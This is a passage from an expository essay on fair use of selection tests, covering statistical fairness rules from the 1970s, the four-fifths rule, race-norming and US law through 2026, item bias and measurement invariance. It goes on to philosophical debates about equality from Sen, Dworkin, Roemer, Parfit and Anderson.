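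Petersen and Novick concluded that these models contradict themselves, since the argument for each supports its converse equally well. Their conclusion seems right for Thorndike's rule, which rests on a general idea of fair shares. It is less convincing for Cole's, because Cole argued that applicants who would succeed have a claim to a place, but it does not follow that applicants who would fail have a claim to be rejected. Einhorn and Bass's rule avoids the problem because two people with the same risk of failure also have the same chance of success.

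### Utilities instead of definitions

Petersen and Novick recommended that institutions maximise expected utility rather than keep looking for the right ratio. Alan Gross and Wen-huey Su had proposed a model of this kind in 1975, and Petersen (1976), in *An Expected Utility Model for “Optimal” Selection*, worked out its mathematics. The institution assigns a value to each of the four outcomes in the confusion matrix, separately for each group, and then sets the cutoffs that give the highest average value.

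Suppose a college assigns a value of 1 to admitting a student who succeeds, −1 to admitting one who fails, and 0 to any rejection. If an applicant has a probability p of success, the expected utility of admission is p − (1 − p), or 2p − 1, which is positive when p is above one half. If the college instead values a minority student's success at 2, the expected utility of admitting a minority applicant becomes 2p − (1 − p), or 3p − 1, which is positive when p is above one third.

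When places are limited, the college admits people in order of expected utility, so the last person admitted from each group should add the same amount. If the last majority student admitted has a 69 per cent chance of success, that student adds 0.38, the same as a minority applicant with a 46 per cent chance. In Cole's Case B, 400 majority and 100 minority applicants compete for 100 places. The doubled value leads to cutoffs of about 0.85 for the majority and −0.18 for the minority, so the college would admit about 20 per cent of the majority and 21 per cent of the minority.

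One can also start from the cutoffs that a rule produces and calculate how much a minority student's success would have to be worth for those cutoffs to be the best ones. The table shows the results for the rules in Case B, with the other values as above.

| Rule | Chance of success of last majority student admitted | Chance of success of last minority student admitted | Implied value of a minority success |
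|---|---|---|---|
| Regression and employer's models | 0.66 | 0.66 | 1 |
| Thorndike | 0.67 | 0.53 | about 1.6 |
| Cole | 0.68 | 0.50 | about 1.7 |
| Darlington, k = 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.46 | about 2 |

In *A Decision Theory Approach to the Problem of Fair Selection*, Su (1976) used this kind of reasoning against all the earlier definitions. A college that follows one of these definitions acts as if it had chosen certain utilities, even if no one there has considered them. The regression and employer's models treat mistakes in the two groups as equally bad. Thorndike's and Cole's rules give more weight to the group with the lower average and the less accurate predictions.

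Su's more serious objection was that these hidden values change with the data. In Case B, for example, Thorndike's rule implies a value of 1.6 for a minority success. Even if nobody changes their mind about what a minority student's success is worth, that value rises to about 1.9 when the college raises the pass mark for performance by one standard deviation, and falls to about 1.2 when it lowers the mark by the same amount.

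The utility approach makes the choice of utilities explicit but provides no method for choosing them. Su accepted this and wrote that "a universal procedure for fair selection can never exist", because people who disagree with the utilities will think the selection unfair. In a second paper in the March issue, Novick and Petersen likewise rejected parity between groups as the basis for selection and wanted institutions to state what they value.

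A college may be reluctant to announce that it values one student's success twice as much as another's. It may also choose these utilities to get the admissions it already wants. Raju, Steinhaus and colleagues later applied expected utility to a simpler model of job success in *A Logistic Regression Model for Personnel Selection*. They noted that an employer could avoid unequal selection rates by defining the utilities differently for the two groups. This is mathematically legitimate, but the utilities then no longer explain why the selection is fair.

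### Three ethical positions

John Hunter and Frank Schmidt published another review in 1976, in *Psychological Bulletin*, and sorted the dispute by its ethics. They described three positions that cannot all be satisfied:

1. Unqualified individualism: choose the people with the highest predicted performance, using any information that improves the prediction, including race or sex.
2. Qualified individualism: choose by predicted performance, but never use race or sex as a predictor, even if the prediction suffers.
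3. Quotas: give each group a share of the places, because each has a claim to one.

The three positions differ on the third college in Cleary's study, where a common regression line predicted higher grades for Black students than they earned. An unqualified individualist would use a separate line for each group, which would lower the predictions for Black applicants. A qualified individualist would keep the common line and accept the error. Someone who believes in quotas would first set each group's share of places, then use the test only to choose within each group.

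Hunter and Schmidt connected Cleary's definition with unqualified individualism and treated Thorndike's as a way of setting quotas. Darlington's fourth condition, under which the groups do not differ on the test, fits quotas most directly. Cole's rule is harder to place because it usually needs separate cutoffs, as quotas do, but the argument for it concerns what individual applicants deserve.

Their review also explains why proving a theorem about two definitions rarely persuades anyone to give one up. A qualified individualist already knows that ignoring race can make predictions worse, and thinks race should be ignored anyway.

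Hunter and Schmidt also argued that one cannot define the fair use of a test without a theory of what causes the differences between groups. Suppose that minority students get lower grades than majority students with the same test score. If this is because more of them have to work long hours in paid jobs, the college could ask applicants about their jobs, and it would be wrong to lower the prediction for a minority applicant who does not need a job. If lecturers mark minority students harshly, a lower prediction would build that unfairness into admissions. The regression lines could be identical in both cases.

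This conclusion is persuasive, but it makes agreement harder, because people who already disagree about values must now agree about causes as well. The two reviewers themselves disagreed about values. In a later reply to Darlington, they conceded that they could not agree with each other on a definition of test fairness.

### A fair test in a small sample

All the definitions are also hard to apply reliably, because an institution usually has data on few minority applicants, and in a small sample a fair test can look unfair by chance. Lewis (1979), in *A Comparison of Three Models for Determining Test Fairness*, studied this problem for the Federal Aviation Administration, which trained air traffic controllers in a pass-fail course.

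Lewis used a computer to generate 100 samples of 1,000 imaginary applicants. In each sample, 100 people chosen at random became the minority group and the other 900 the majority. Both groups came from the same population, so any difference between them was due to chance. The correlation between the test and later performance was 0.3 or 0.4, and the pass rate for each was 60, 70 or 80 per cent, which gave 18 combinations.

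For each combination, Lewis calculated the quantities in Thorndike's, Cole's and Linn's conditions and divided the majority's figure by the minority's. (Attributions already differed, as Lewis credited Cole's condition to Darlington and Linn's to Einhorn and Bass.) With a fair test, the ratio should be 1. It averaged 1.00 or 1.01 for all three conditions, with a standard deviation of 0.05 or 0.06, and ranged from 0.86 to 1.20 for Cole's and Linn's conditions and from 0.88 to 1.15 for Thorndike's. A ratio of 1.20 under Linn's condition means that the share of selected people who succeeded was a fifth higher in the majority than in the minority, although the groups did not differ.

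Lewis had expected Thorndike's ratio to be steadier than the others because it does not depend on how well the test predicts. But it was not clearly steadier, and Lewis found no compelling statistical reason to prefer any of the three. The choice would have to depend on the institution's aims and government decisions.

Some of the simulation's figures are odd. In one case the intended correlation was 0.4, but the average across the small groups was 0.57. Chance can easily produce 0.57 in one sample of 100 people, but the average of 100 independent samples should be much closer to 0.4. Something other than sampling error probably affected the simulation, so its exact ranges are less reliable than the general warning.

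### The four-fifths rule

In August 1978 the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the Civil Service Commission and the Departments of Justice and Labor issued the Uniform Guidelines on Employee Selection Procedures. Under the guidelines, a selection procedure has an adverse impact if any racial, ethnic or sex group's selection rate is below four-fifths of the highest group's rate.

This four-fifths rule is a relaxed form of independence, but it does not determine whether a test is lawful. As Camilli explains, adverse impact shifts the burden of proof to the employer, who must show that the practice is related to the job and consistent with business necessity. Even then, the employer can lose by refusing an alternative with less impact. Courts have not applied the four-fifths rule rigidly.

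Under the guidelines' second definition, which is close to Cleary's, a procedure is unfair when members of one group perform better or worse on the job than others with the same scores. A test could fail the first check and pass this one, as the test in Case B does. There, selecting by predicted performance gives the minority a selection rate less than a fifth of the majority's. Thorndike's rule raises the ratio to about 0.62 and Cole's to about 0.78, which is still just too low to pass the first check.

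Small samples make the four-fifths rule unreliable. Suppose an employer has 100 minority and 900 majority applicants and selects 20 per cent of them, and there is no real difference between the two groups. The minority selection rate will still fall below four-fifths of the majority rate by chance about one time in six.

Lewis also pointed out that, at the aviation agency, Thorndike's rule might give each group a fair share of places on the training course but admit minority trainees with a lower chance of passing. More of them would then fail, and since the guidelines also covered decisions about whom to retain, the adverse impact would reappear at the end of the course. Lewis suggested recruiting applicants with better prospects, and expected the courts to settle which model was acceptable.

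### Race-norming and the law since 1991

In the 1980s the US Employment Service, which referred job seekers to employers, tried to solve the problem by changing the scores. It reported each person's result on its General Aptitude Test Battery as a percentile within their racial or ethnic group. Critics called this race-norming. In Case B, a minority applicant with a score of 0 would be at the 84th percentile, and a majority applicant would need a score of 1 to reach the same percentile. Selecting the top fifth by percentile would produce the same admissions as Darlington's method with k = 0.5.

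A committee of the National Academy of Sciences defended adjustments to the scores in 1989, for reasons close to Cole's. The test predicted performance weakly, so it screened out capable minority workers more often than capable majority workers. But in the Civil Rights Act of 1991, Congress prohibited employers from adjusting test scores, or using different cutoffs, on the basis of race, colour, religion, sex or national origin. For hiring, this ruled out the separate cutoffs that Thorndike, Cole and Darlington needed in Case B.

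The same Act wrote into statute the principle from *Griggs* that a practice can be unlawful because of its disparate impact, even if nobody intended to discriminate. An employer might therefore have to justify unequal selection rates even though the most direct way of equalising them was illegal. Borsboom, Romeijn and Wicherts mention this obstacle in *Measurement Invariance Versus Selection Invariance* when they consider using different cutoffs for different groups.

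On 9 June 2026 the Office of Legal Counsel (2026), which advises the executive branch on the law, told the EEOC that its 1978 guidelines rested on an unconstitutional reading of the Civil Rights Act. The Justice Department said the guidelines pressured employers to discriminate by race. Mondaq reported that, under the opinion, aptitude tests and similar procedures would be presumed to be related to the job, and employers would be liable only for practices with no plausible connection to the job. Former agency leaders replied that the Supreme Court had enforced the disparate-impact rules for many years without finding a conflict with the Constitution, according to Husch Blackwell's *EEOC Rescinds 40-Year-Old Guidance*.

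According to the National Law Review, the EEOC's agenda projected a final rule in November 2026 that would withdraw the agency's interpretation of the guidelines from January 2027. Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance* reported that the proposal had gone to the White House for review.

Withdrawing the guidelines would not repeal the statute, so employers would still be liable for disparate impact, as Daily Report's *Beyond the Uniform Guidelines* (2026) pointed out. The EEOC is less likely to pursue such cases, however, because its enforcement plan prioritises intentional discrimination. In education, private citizens had already lost much of this protection in 2001, when the Supreme Court held in *Alexander v. Sandoval* that they could not sue over the disparate impact of federally funded programmes.

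### From whole tests to single questions

Comparing scores with grades or job ratings reveals little if the grades or ratings are themselves biased. Partly for this reason, researchers turned to the test's own questions, called items. The simplest method is to look for items that one group answers correctly more often than another. *Detecting and Correcting Test Item Bias with a Logistic Response Model* rejects this method because it works only if ability has the same distribution in both groups. For example, a good arithmetic question will show a gap if one group has had better arithmetic teaching.

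Researchers therefore compared people of similar ability. An item shows differential item functioning if people of equal ability from different groups have different chances of answering it correctly. Suppose 100 people from each group have the same total score on a test. If 70 from the majority and 50 from the minority answer an item correctly, the odds of a correct answer are 70 to 30 for the majority and 50 to 50 for the minority, a ratio of about 2.3. In the 1980s Educational Testing Service adopted a method that averages such ratios over all levels of total score. If the average is far from 1, reviewers examine the item and decide whether to keep it.

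The definition resembles separation, with ability in place of the outcome, so the test developer can check an item without waiting years to see who succeeds. But the total score used to measure ability comes from the same test. If every item puts the minority at the same disadvantage, people with equal totals are not equally able, and the method may not detect the problem. A flagged item may also be reasonable. For example, a vocabulary question about farming could favour people from the countryside in a test for agricultural colleges, where that knowledge matters.

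Nancy Cole, who had since been president of Educational Testing Service, and Michael Zieky reviewed the whole effort in *The New Faces of Fairness* (Cole and Zieky, 2001). Hutchinson and Mitchell quote the review's verdict that the research begun in the late 1960s was "ultimately disappointing". The research had produced no generally accepted way to determine whether a test is fair, and no statistic that could determine whether a single item is fair. The verdict carries some weight because Cole had proposed one of the best-known rules herself. But it judges the research by whether it found a technical solution, and Hunter and Schmidt had said 25 years earlier that it could not find one.

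### Whether the research stopped

Test researchers proposed few new selection rules after the 1976 papers, and the search for the right cutoffs nearly stopped. But other researchers went on comparing regression lines for decades, largely by Cleary's definition. By 2010 they had reached an unusual degree of agreement. *Revival of Test Bias Research in Preemployment Testing* (Aguinis, Culpepper and Pierce) describes this agreement in order to dispute it.

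The accepted view was that the line predicting job performance from test scores seldom differs in slope between groups, meaning that an extra point on the test usually predicts the same improvement for everyone. If the lines differ, they differ in intercept, the height of the line, usually in a way that overpredicts the performance of minority workers. Professional guidance for personnel psychologists repeated this view. It also distinguished bias, which it treated as a statistical matter, from fairness, which it treated as a social matter with at least four possible definitions. Writers in the 1970s had often used the two words together.

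Aguinis and colleagues objected that most studies could not have detected different slopes. The median sample was 68 people in a review of 406 studies from 1954 to 1969, and only 113 in 86 later studies. Even large studies could miss a difference. One, with 17,020 white and 1,212 Black workers, found no statistically significant difference in slope. Aguinis and colleagues estimated, with some assumptions about the quality of the data, that it had only a 10 per cent chance of detecting a difference of the size it observed. For an 80 per cent chance, it would have needed about 90,000 white and 32,000 Black workers, as well as much more reliable ratings of their performance.

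The estimated chance was only 5 per cent for a second comparison in the same study, but the two correlations were 0.15 and 0.14, and a difference that small would hardly matter to an applicant.

The differences in intercept might also be partly an artefact of random error in the test scores. Suppose that each extra point of ability improves performance by half a point in both groups, that the groups' average ability differs by one point, and that random error makes up a fifth of the variation in test scores within each group. The error flattens each group's regression line, so that an extra point on the test predicts an improvement of only 0.4. The difference in test scores therefore accounts for only 0.4 of the 0.5-point difference in average performance, and the other 0.1 appears as a lower intercept for the group with the lower average. By Cleary's definition the test is biased in that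 group's favour, although equally able people in the two groups perform equally well and have the same expected score.

Aguinis and colleagues checked such effects in a simulation with more than three million combinations of conditions and almost 16 billion samples. A simulation can show only that a finding might be an artefact, but that still makes the consensus about selection tests less secure than the number of studies behind it suggests.

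Borsboom and colleagues (2008) questioned Cleary's definition. They thought a test should meet measurement invariance, which requires that people with the same ability have the same distribution of scores, whatever their group. If X is the score, θ the ability and g the group, p(X | θ, g) must equal p(X | θ). The same requirement underlies differential item functioning, but here it applies to the whole score. Many psychologists had assumed that measurement invariance was nearly equivalent to equal regression lines. But Roger Millsap had proved in 1997 that, except in some unusual cases, a test cannot have both properties if the groups differ in ability.

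Borsboom and colleagues chose measurement invariance for several reasons. Cleary's definition depends on which outcome a researcher picks and when the researcher measures it. Also, if the groups differ in average ability, a test developer can sometimes make the regression lines equal by adding items that are biased against the lower-scoring group, which would make the test less biased under Cleary's definition.

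Borsboom and colleagues then proved that a test with measurement invariance generally will not work equally well for both groups when it is used with a single cutoff. They counted a test as working equally well if both groups had the same true positive rate, true negative rate, positive predictive value and negative predictive value. Several colleagues had thought that measurement invariance guaranteed this.

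Their own example has two groups of people who are all suitable for a job and should all pass the test. The test wrongly rejects 16 per cent of people at ability level 1 and 2 per cent at level 2, whatever their group. In the lower group, 80 per cent are at level 1 and 20 per cent at level 2, so the test rejects 0.8 × 0.16 + 0.2 × 0.02, or about 13 per cent of them. In the higher group the proportions are reversed, and the test rejects about 5 per cent. The rates differ because more people in the lower group are close to the cutoff, where mistakes are common.

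If ability is normally distributed with the same spread in both groups, the group with the higher average always has the higher true positive rate and positive predictive value. The other group has the higher true negative rate and negative predictive value. If the spreads differ as well, at least one of these four measures must still differ between the groups.

Borsboom and colleagues noted that parts of their result correspond to inconsistencies that Darlington, and Petersen and Novick, had found between scores and outcomes in the 1970s. Their own result concerned ability itself, so a better measure of job performance would not remove the inconsistency. They concluded that measurement invariance could define an unbiased test but not a fair use of one, and doubted that fair use could be defined unambiguously.

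## 1979 to 1999: philosophers list what equality could mean

While test researchers disagreed about which rates a college should equalise, moral philosophers were arguing about a broader question: if people ought to be equal, in what respect? The economist Amartya Sen gave the debate its usual name and its best-known case in *Equality of What?* (1979), a lecture at Stanford University.

### Two people and 100 units of income

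Two people share 100 units of income, and one of them is disabled. Sen supposed that the disabled person gets half as much utility (happiness, or satisfied desire) as the other person from any given income. Sen used no formula, but a simple one can illustrate the consequences. The other person's utility is the square root of their income, so each extra unit adds less than the one before, and the disabled person's utility is half the square root of their own income.

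| What is equal | Disabled person's income | Other person's income | Disabled person's utility | Other person's utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income | 50 | 50 | 3.5 | 7.1 |
| Utility from the next unit of income | 20 | 80 | 2.2 | 8.9 |
| Total utility | 80 | 20 | 4.5 | 4.5 |

The second row shows the utilitarian division. Utilitarians want the largest sum of utility, so they move income to whoever would gain more from the next unit until both would gain the same. This is equality in one sense, because a gain counts the same whoever receives it. But in this example the division takes 30 units from the person who was already worse off. Sen did not think this would always happen, since a disabled person who gained more than others from extra income would receive more of it.

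Equal total utility helps the disabled person, but it needs a further rule for ranking outcomes that are all unequal. The natural candidate is leximin, which ranks outcomes by the utility of the worst-off person, then, if there is a tie, by that of the second worst-off, and so on. Leximin ranks utilities of 3 and 2 above 4 and 1, which may be reasonable, but it also ranks them above 10 and 1. It lets a tiny gain for the worst-off person outweigh losses to a million others. Limiting the rule to conflicts between exactly two people would not avoid this under conditions common in social choice theory, because Sen had proved that the limited rule then implies the full one.

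John Rawls, whose *A Theory of Justice* (1971) was the other main target of the lecture, compared people's shares of primary goods rather than their utility. Primary goods are the things every rational person presumably wants: rights, liberties, opportunities, income, wealth and the social bases of self-respect. By this measure, two people with the same rights and 50 units each are equal, even if one is disabled. Rawls warned that hard cases can distract moral judgement by arousing pity. Sen answered that leaving them out may guarantee the opposite mistake. Needs also vary with climate, work, health and body size, so the problem is not limited to a few hard cases.

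Sen then changed the example so that the disabled person, because of a cheerful temperament or an expected reward in the afterlife, is as happy as the other person on the same income, but still gains less from an extra unit of income. Utilitarians, Rawls and supporters of equal utility would then have no reason to help. Anyone who still thinks this person should have a wheelchair must be thinking of what the person is unable to do. Sen called the missing idea basic capabilities, such as being able to move about, get enough food, or take part in the life of the community.

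If a wheelchair and adapted transport cost 20 units, equal mobility with equal money left over requires an income of 60 for the wheelchair user and 40 for the other person. Happiness is then probably unequal too, since the cheerful wheelchair user was as happy as the other person before receiving the extra money. When people differ, equality in one respect brings inequality in another, so someone who favours equality must still choose which kind. Sen later argued in *Inequality Reexamined* that even opponents of egalitarianism, such as the libertarian Robert Nozick, want equality of something.

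### A grammar of equalities

The political scientist Douglas Rae and colleagues made a catalogue out of this difficulty. *Equalities* (1981) sets out what they called a grammar of equality, which divides the idea by a series of distinctions. Four of the main ones can be put as questions, with examples added here:

1. Should the policy be equal, or its result? If one person earns 20 and another 60, giving each of them 10 more is an equal policy, but the gap stays at 40.
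2. Should people receive the same treatment, or treatment that serves them equally well? A hospital that gives every patient the same hour with a doctor does the first.
3. Does equal opportunity mean that everyone competes under the same rules, or that everyone has the same prospect of success?
4. Should equality hold between groups or among persons? Suppose two workers in one group earn 40 and 60, and two in another earn 20 and 40. If the better-paid worker in the second group rises to 80, both groups average 50. But incomes now run from 20 to 80, where before they ran from 20 to 60.

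If people can answer each question independently, these four alone allow sixteen positions, all of which someone could call equality. The book applies its distinctions to medical care, employment, political rights and religion, and explains how two people can both sincerely argue for equality yet oppose each other's policies. Thorndike and Cole, for example, both answered the fourth question in favour of groups but disagreed about which ratio should be equal. People can use such a grammar to locate a disagreement, but it gives them no reason to choose one answer over another.

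### Welfare, resources and what people can answer for

Philosophers in the 1980s mostly argued about the narrower question of what people should have equal amounts of, or equal chances to get. In *What Is the Point of Equality?*, Elizabeth Anderson (1999) surveyed their answers to argue against nearly all of them.

The first answer is welfare, which these writers understood as the satisfaction of a person's informed preferences. Ronald Dworkin objected in 1981 that some people have expensive tastes. Equalizing welfare would give a larger income to someone who needs champagne to be as content as others are with beer, and people with modest tastes would pay for it. Rawls had already objected, in a passage Sen quotes, that some people enjoy seeing others have less liberty, and that a measure of satisfaction counts this enjoyment like any other.

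Dworkin proposed equal resources instead, with each person responsible for living within their share. A division is equal if it is "envy-free", meaning that nobody would rather have someone else's share. That works for land and money, but health and talent are also resources, and they cannot be transferred between people. Dworkin therefore imagined an insurance market in which everyone faces the same risks and chooses how much cover to buy. Suppose one person in a hundred will become paralysed, and that people would each buy £50,000 of cover if they did not know who it would be. A fair premium is £500, so the state taxes everyone £500 and pays £50,000 to each person who becomes paralysed. The scheme covers brute luck, which people could not reasonably foresee or avoid, but not option luck, which results from a risk they chose to take.

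Critics replied that people want resources for what resources do for them, and that many tastes are no more chosen than paralysis is. A paralysed person may want to get around just as much as someone who can walk, but has to pay far more to do it. If that justifies compensation, it is hard to see why an expensive taste that someone neither chose nor can change does not. Dworkin's insurance pays the paralysed person something, but the amount depends on how cautious people would be when buying cover, so it may be more or less than the person needs.

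Richard Arneson argued for equal opportunity for welfare. People should start with equal chances of satisfying their preferences, and any inequality that later results from their voluntary choices is acceptable. On this view, someone who deliberately acquires a taste for champagne must pay for it, but someone whose ordinary taste becomes expensive because of an unforeseeable shortage may have a claim to help. Anderson objected that, under certain conditions, the state would have to subsidise extremely costly religious ceremonies because believers feel bound to perform them. Sen's example of the cheerful disabled person seems a more serious difficulty, since that person may have as good a chance of welfare as anyone and still be unable to leave the house.

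In his own study called *Equality of What?*, G. A. Cohen took Sen to be asking which metric egalitarians should use. Cohen preferred equal access to advantage, where advantage is a mixture of resources, opportunities for welfare and a person's own capabilities. He wanted to remove every disadvantage that a person is not responsible for. He deliberately used "access", which is wider than "opportunity". As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Equality of Opportunity* entry explains, people do not usually say that someone with a weak body lacks the opportunity to become a professional athlete, but that person does lack access to the career.

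On Cohen's view, the cheerful person gets the wheelchair, but someone who can walk and is gloomy by temperament may also have a claim. Anderson thought this second claim showed that something was wrong with the view. The view also has no common unit for gloom and immobility, so somebody must decide how much of one is as bad as a given amount of the other.

Sen admitted in 1979 that capabilities raise the same problem, and thought that any weighting of them would depend partly on a society's conventions. In later work he distinguished functionings, which are states such as being healthy, literate or mobile, from capabilities, which are the sets of functionings a person is able to achieve. The distinction leaves room for choice, because a person who fasts may eat as little as a person who starves but has the capability to eat more. Capability is also hard to observe, since other people can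 see only what a person actually does. Some capabilities are also more important than others. Anderson, who accepted much of Sen's approach, asked whether the state should pay for card-playing lessons or luxury holidays in Tahiti.

### Kinds of equal opportunity

In arguments about colleges and jobs, "equal opportunity" usually refers to a competition for particular places. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia, the concept is essentially contested even in this sense, because people disagree about which obstacles make an opportunity unequal.

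The weakest version of formal equality of opportunity requires only that no law or threat keep anyone from competing. This requirement can offer little protection. American states, for example, kept Black citizens from voting without mentioning race by using literacy tests and "grandfather clauses", which allowed only people whose grandfathers had voted to vote. Stronger formal versions also forbid nepotism and direct discrimination, and meritocratic versions add that the best-qualified applicant must win.

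An applicant's qualifications can depend on other people's prejudices. Suppose a restaurant owner with no racial prejudice wants a waiter who will bring customers back, and most of the customers despise a racial minority. By that standard, belonging to the minority makes an applicant less qualified. A rule against discrimination and a rule in favour of the best qualified then require different decisions, unless there is a reason not to count the customers' reactions.

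In 1962, the philosopher Bernard Williams illustrated another problem by imagining a society that has always recruited its prestigious warrior class from wealthy families. Reformers open the competition to everyone and select by physical strength, but the wealthy still win every place because everyone else is undernourished. The contest is formally fair, since strength is relevant to fighting and the selectors have picked the strongest candidates. Many people conclude from this case that equal opportunity must also include the chance to become qualified.

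Rawls's fair equality of opportunity does this for social class. It requires open competition and also that people with equal talent and equal willingness to use it have "the same prospects of success regardless of their social class of origin". If 100 equally able and willing children from each of two classes try for good jobs, and 30 from one class succeed but only 10 from the other, the society fails the test. It could pass even if one class won more of the jobs, as long as that class had more such children.

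Talent and willingness are harder to define. A better school improves both, so a rich child may be more talented by 18 because of class. Comparing people by the talent they were born with would avoid this problem, but nobody can measure it reliably, and an employer needs developed skill anyway. Rawls's statement also mentions only class. Susan Moller Okin argued in 1989 that the unequal division of work at home, particularly childcare, restricts women's opportunities even when employers do not discriminate.

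Families threaten any demanding version of equality of opportunity, because some parents give their children more than others do. Rawls asked, "Is the family to be abolished then?" and conceded that equality of opportunity, taken by itself, tends to support abolishing it. Harry Brighouse and Adam Swift later offered a partial answer. They argued that the value of a close relationship between parent and child can justify some inequality, such as the advantage children get from bedtime stories, but that paying for an expensive private school is hardly necessary for that relationship.

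### Roemer's ranks

The economist John Roemer tried to turn the idea of responsibility into something a government could calculate. His theory starts with an objective, such as income or an exam mark. Circumstances are the influences on it that a person cannot control, and people with the same circumstances form a type. Effort is what the person can control, and a policy is the intervention that changes the results. Roemer (2002) writes the objective as u(C, e, φ), a function of circumstances C, effort e and policy φ.

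Effort also depends partly on circumstances. Children of graduates may study more because everyone around them does. Roemer therefore measures a person's degree of effort by their rank within their type, the group of people who share their circumstances. The spread of effort is a feature of the type that no member chose, but each member is responsible for their place in it.

Suppose the parents of type 1 students did not go to university and the parents of type 2 students did. The table gives weekly hours of study for three students of each type, and their exam marks before and after the state moves some teachers to the schools that type 1 students attend. The hours stay the same.

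| Rank within type | Type 1 hours | Type 1 mark, before | Type 1 mark, after | Type 2 hours | Type 2 mark, before | Type 2 mark, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lowest | 5 | 40 | 55 | 10 | 60 | 57 |
| Middle | 10 | 50 | 66 | 20 | 75 | 71 |
| Highest | 15 | 60 | 77 | 30 | 90 | 85 |

Before the change, if a type 1 student and a type 2 student each study for 10 hours, the first gets 50 marks and the second gets 60. A comparison by hours would put the unfairness at 10 marks. In Roemer's theory, these two students have not made the same degree of effort, because the first is in the middle of type 1 and the second is at the bottom of type 2. Under his theory, the first student should be compared with the student in the middle of type 2, who gets 75, so the gap is 25 marks.

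In *How to Equalize Opportunities*, Roemer (2009) considers opportunities equal when students at the same rank get the same mark whatever their type. When no policy can achieve this, he takes the mark of the worse-off type at each rank and chooses the policy that gives these marks the highest average. Here that average rises from 50 to 66. The type 1 marks still range from 55 to 77, but Roemer accepts inequality within a type as the reward for effort.

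The result depends heavily on which circumstances the state records. If the type 1 student with the lowest mark spends every evening caring for a sick parent, and the state doesn't record this as a circumstance, the formula treats the student as lazy. *Roemer on Equality of Opportunity* (2001) objects more generally that sorting people into types and ranking their effort conflates factors that should be kept separate. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Justice and Bad Luck* entry raises the old worry that a person's effort may be inseparable from their talent. Adding more circumstances would solve some of these problems. But if the state counted everything that shapes effort as a circumstance, each type might contain only one person, leaving no ranks to compare.

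### Levelling down

In *Equality or Priority?*, the text of a 1991 lecture, Derek Parfit (1995) asked what is wrong with inequality. Telic egalitarians think it is bad in itself if some people are worse off than others. Deontic egalitarians object to inequality for some other moral reason, usually because it involves injustice, which requires that somebody has done wrong. Suppose someone is about to share out goods equally when a gust of wind scatters them unevenly. A telic egalitarian has a reason to redistribute them, but a deontic egalitarian may have none, because the wind has wronged nobody.

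Parfit's levelling-down objection is aimed at the telic view, which holds that inequality is bad in itself. If that is true, removing inequality must be an improvement in one respect, however it happens. Suppose a natural disaster ruins everyone who is well off and helps nobody else, or that, in a world where some people are blind, everyone else loses their sight. A telic egalitarian has to say that each event makes things better in one respect, although it is better for no one, and many people find that absurd.

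Egalitarians can reply that they value other things besides equality. Parfit illustrates this with three outcomes. In the first, everyone is at 150. In the second, half are at 199 and half at 200, and in the third, half are at 101 and half at 200. Someone who cares about both equality and the total will probably rank the second outcome highest and the third lowest. They can condemn blinding the sighted as strongly as anyone, because the harm far outweighs the gain in equality. Egalitarians therefore don't have to welcome the disaster, all things considered. But they still have to say that it was good in one respect, and someone who thinks an outcome can be better only by being better for somebody will reject that claim.

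A deontic egalitarian can avoid the levelling down objection by holding that there is reason to remove inequality only when doing so helps the people who are worse off. But this view does not apply to some inequalities. Parfit imagines a world divided by an ocean that nobody has crossed, with half the people at 100 and half at 200, and asks whether it would be better if everyone were at 140. Nobody has caused the inequality or could correct it, so a deontic egalitarian cannot call the first state worse on grounds of equality. Parfit suggests that we could instead prefer the second state by giving priority to people who are badly off simply because they are badly off, whatever anyone else has, and this view gives no reason to favour levelling down.

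Parfit set aside the question of how to compare different patterns of inequality, noting only that it can be hard. Larry Temkin addressed it in his book *Inequality* (1993), arguing that people draw on several different ideas when they judge how unequal an outcome is. A worse-off person might have a complaint against the best-off person, against the average, or against everyone who has more, and there are several ways to combine these complaints. A small example with ten people, each at either 5 or 10, illustrates the problem.

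| Number of people at 5 | Largest gap | Total shortfall from the best-off | Total shortfall from the average | Each worse-off person's shortfall from the average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 | 5 | 4.5 | 4.5 |
| 5 | 5 | 25 | 12.5 | 2.5 |
| 9 | 5 | 45 | 4.5 | 0.5 |

The three outcomes are equally unequal if inequality is measured by the largest gap. The outcome with nine people at 5 is the worst if the measure is the total shortfall from the best-off, and the outcome with five people there is the worst if it is the total shortfall from the average. The outcome with a single person at the bottom is the worst if the measure is how far each person at the bottom falls below the average. So even people who agree about what should be equal (the criterion, in the terms used for fairness) and have complete figures may disagree about how to measure inequality, and therefore about whether a change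 has reduced it.

### Shares and relations

Anderson thought that philosophers arguing about what to distribute had neglected the aims of egalitarian movements. Those movements had fought slavery, caste, racism and the subordination of women, in which some people ranked as superior to others. Academic egalitarians instead discussed compensation for bad luck. Anderson called their shared view "luck egalitarianism", the view that people should not be worse off through no fault or choice of their own.

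Anderson argued that this view fails to treat people with equal respect. In its pure form, it abandons people who imprudently failed to insure themselves. It also humiliates those it helps, because to receive compensation, untalented people must prove that they lack talent and don't merely prefer leisure. And it requires officials to make intrusive judgements about how responsible people are for their lives.

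Anderson proposed democratic equality in place of equal luck. On this view, people are equals when each accepts a duty to justify their actions by principles the others can accept, and nobody has to grovel to be heard. Goods still matter, as means to such relations or as part of them. Everyone is entitled to the capabilities they need to escape oppression and to take part as an equal in politics, work and public life. Sometimes that requires exactly equal shares, as with votes, but more often it only requires that people have enough, which is why Anderson supports providing wheelchairs and accessible streets but sees no need to provide lessons in playing cards.

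Luck egalitarians had good answers to some of this. In a reply to critics, Anderson (1999) conceded that compensating people for misfortune does not by itself express contempt for them, and said that the insult lies in particular schemes, such as paying people for being ugly or making them prove they are incompetent. Anderson also accepted that helping a few people reach the threshold is so expensive that a society may have to compromise. How large a compromise is fair seems to be a question about distribution again. Anderson disagreed most deeply with Arneson (1999), who, by Anderson's account, held that equal relations matter only because of their effects on people's welfare.

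The answers in this debate differ in how far anyone could check them by counting. Votes and shares of income or land can be counted. Roemer designed a theory around quantities that a government could estimate once it had chosen which circumstances to consider and how to measure effort. Rawls's principle requires comparing success rates among people of equal talent and willingness, but nobody records those traits. Welfare, access to advantage and capabilities also come in degrees, but a researcher would need proxies to measure them and, for the last two, weights. Formal equality of opportunity is mainly a condition on rules and reasons, so figures on who gets in can suggest a violation but can't prove one. Researchers later tried to match some of these theories with statistical criteria.

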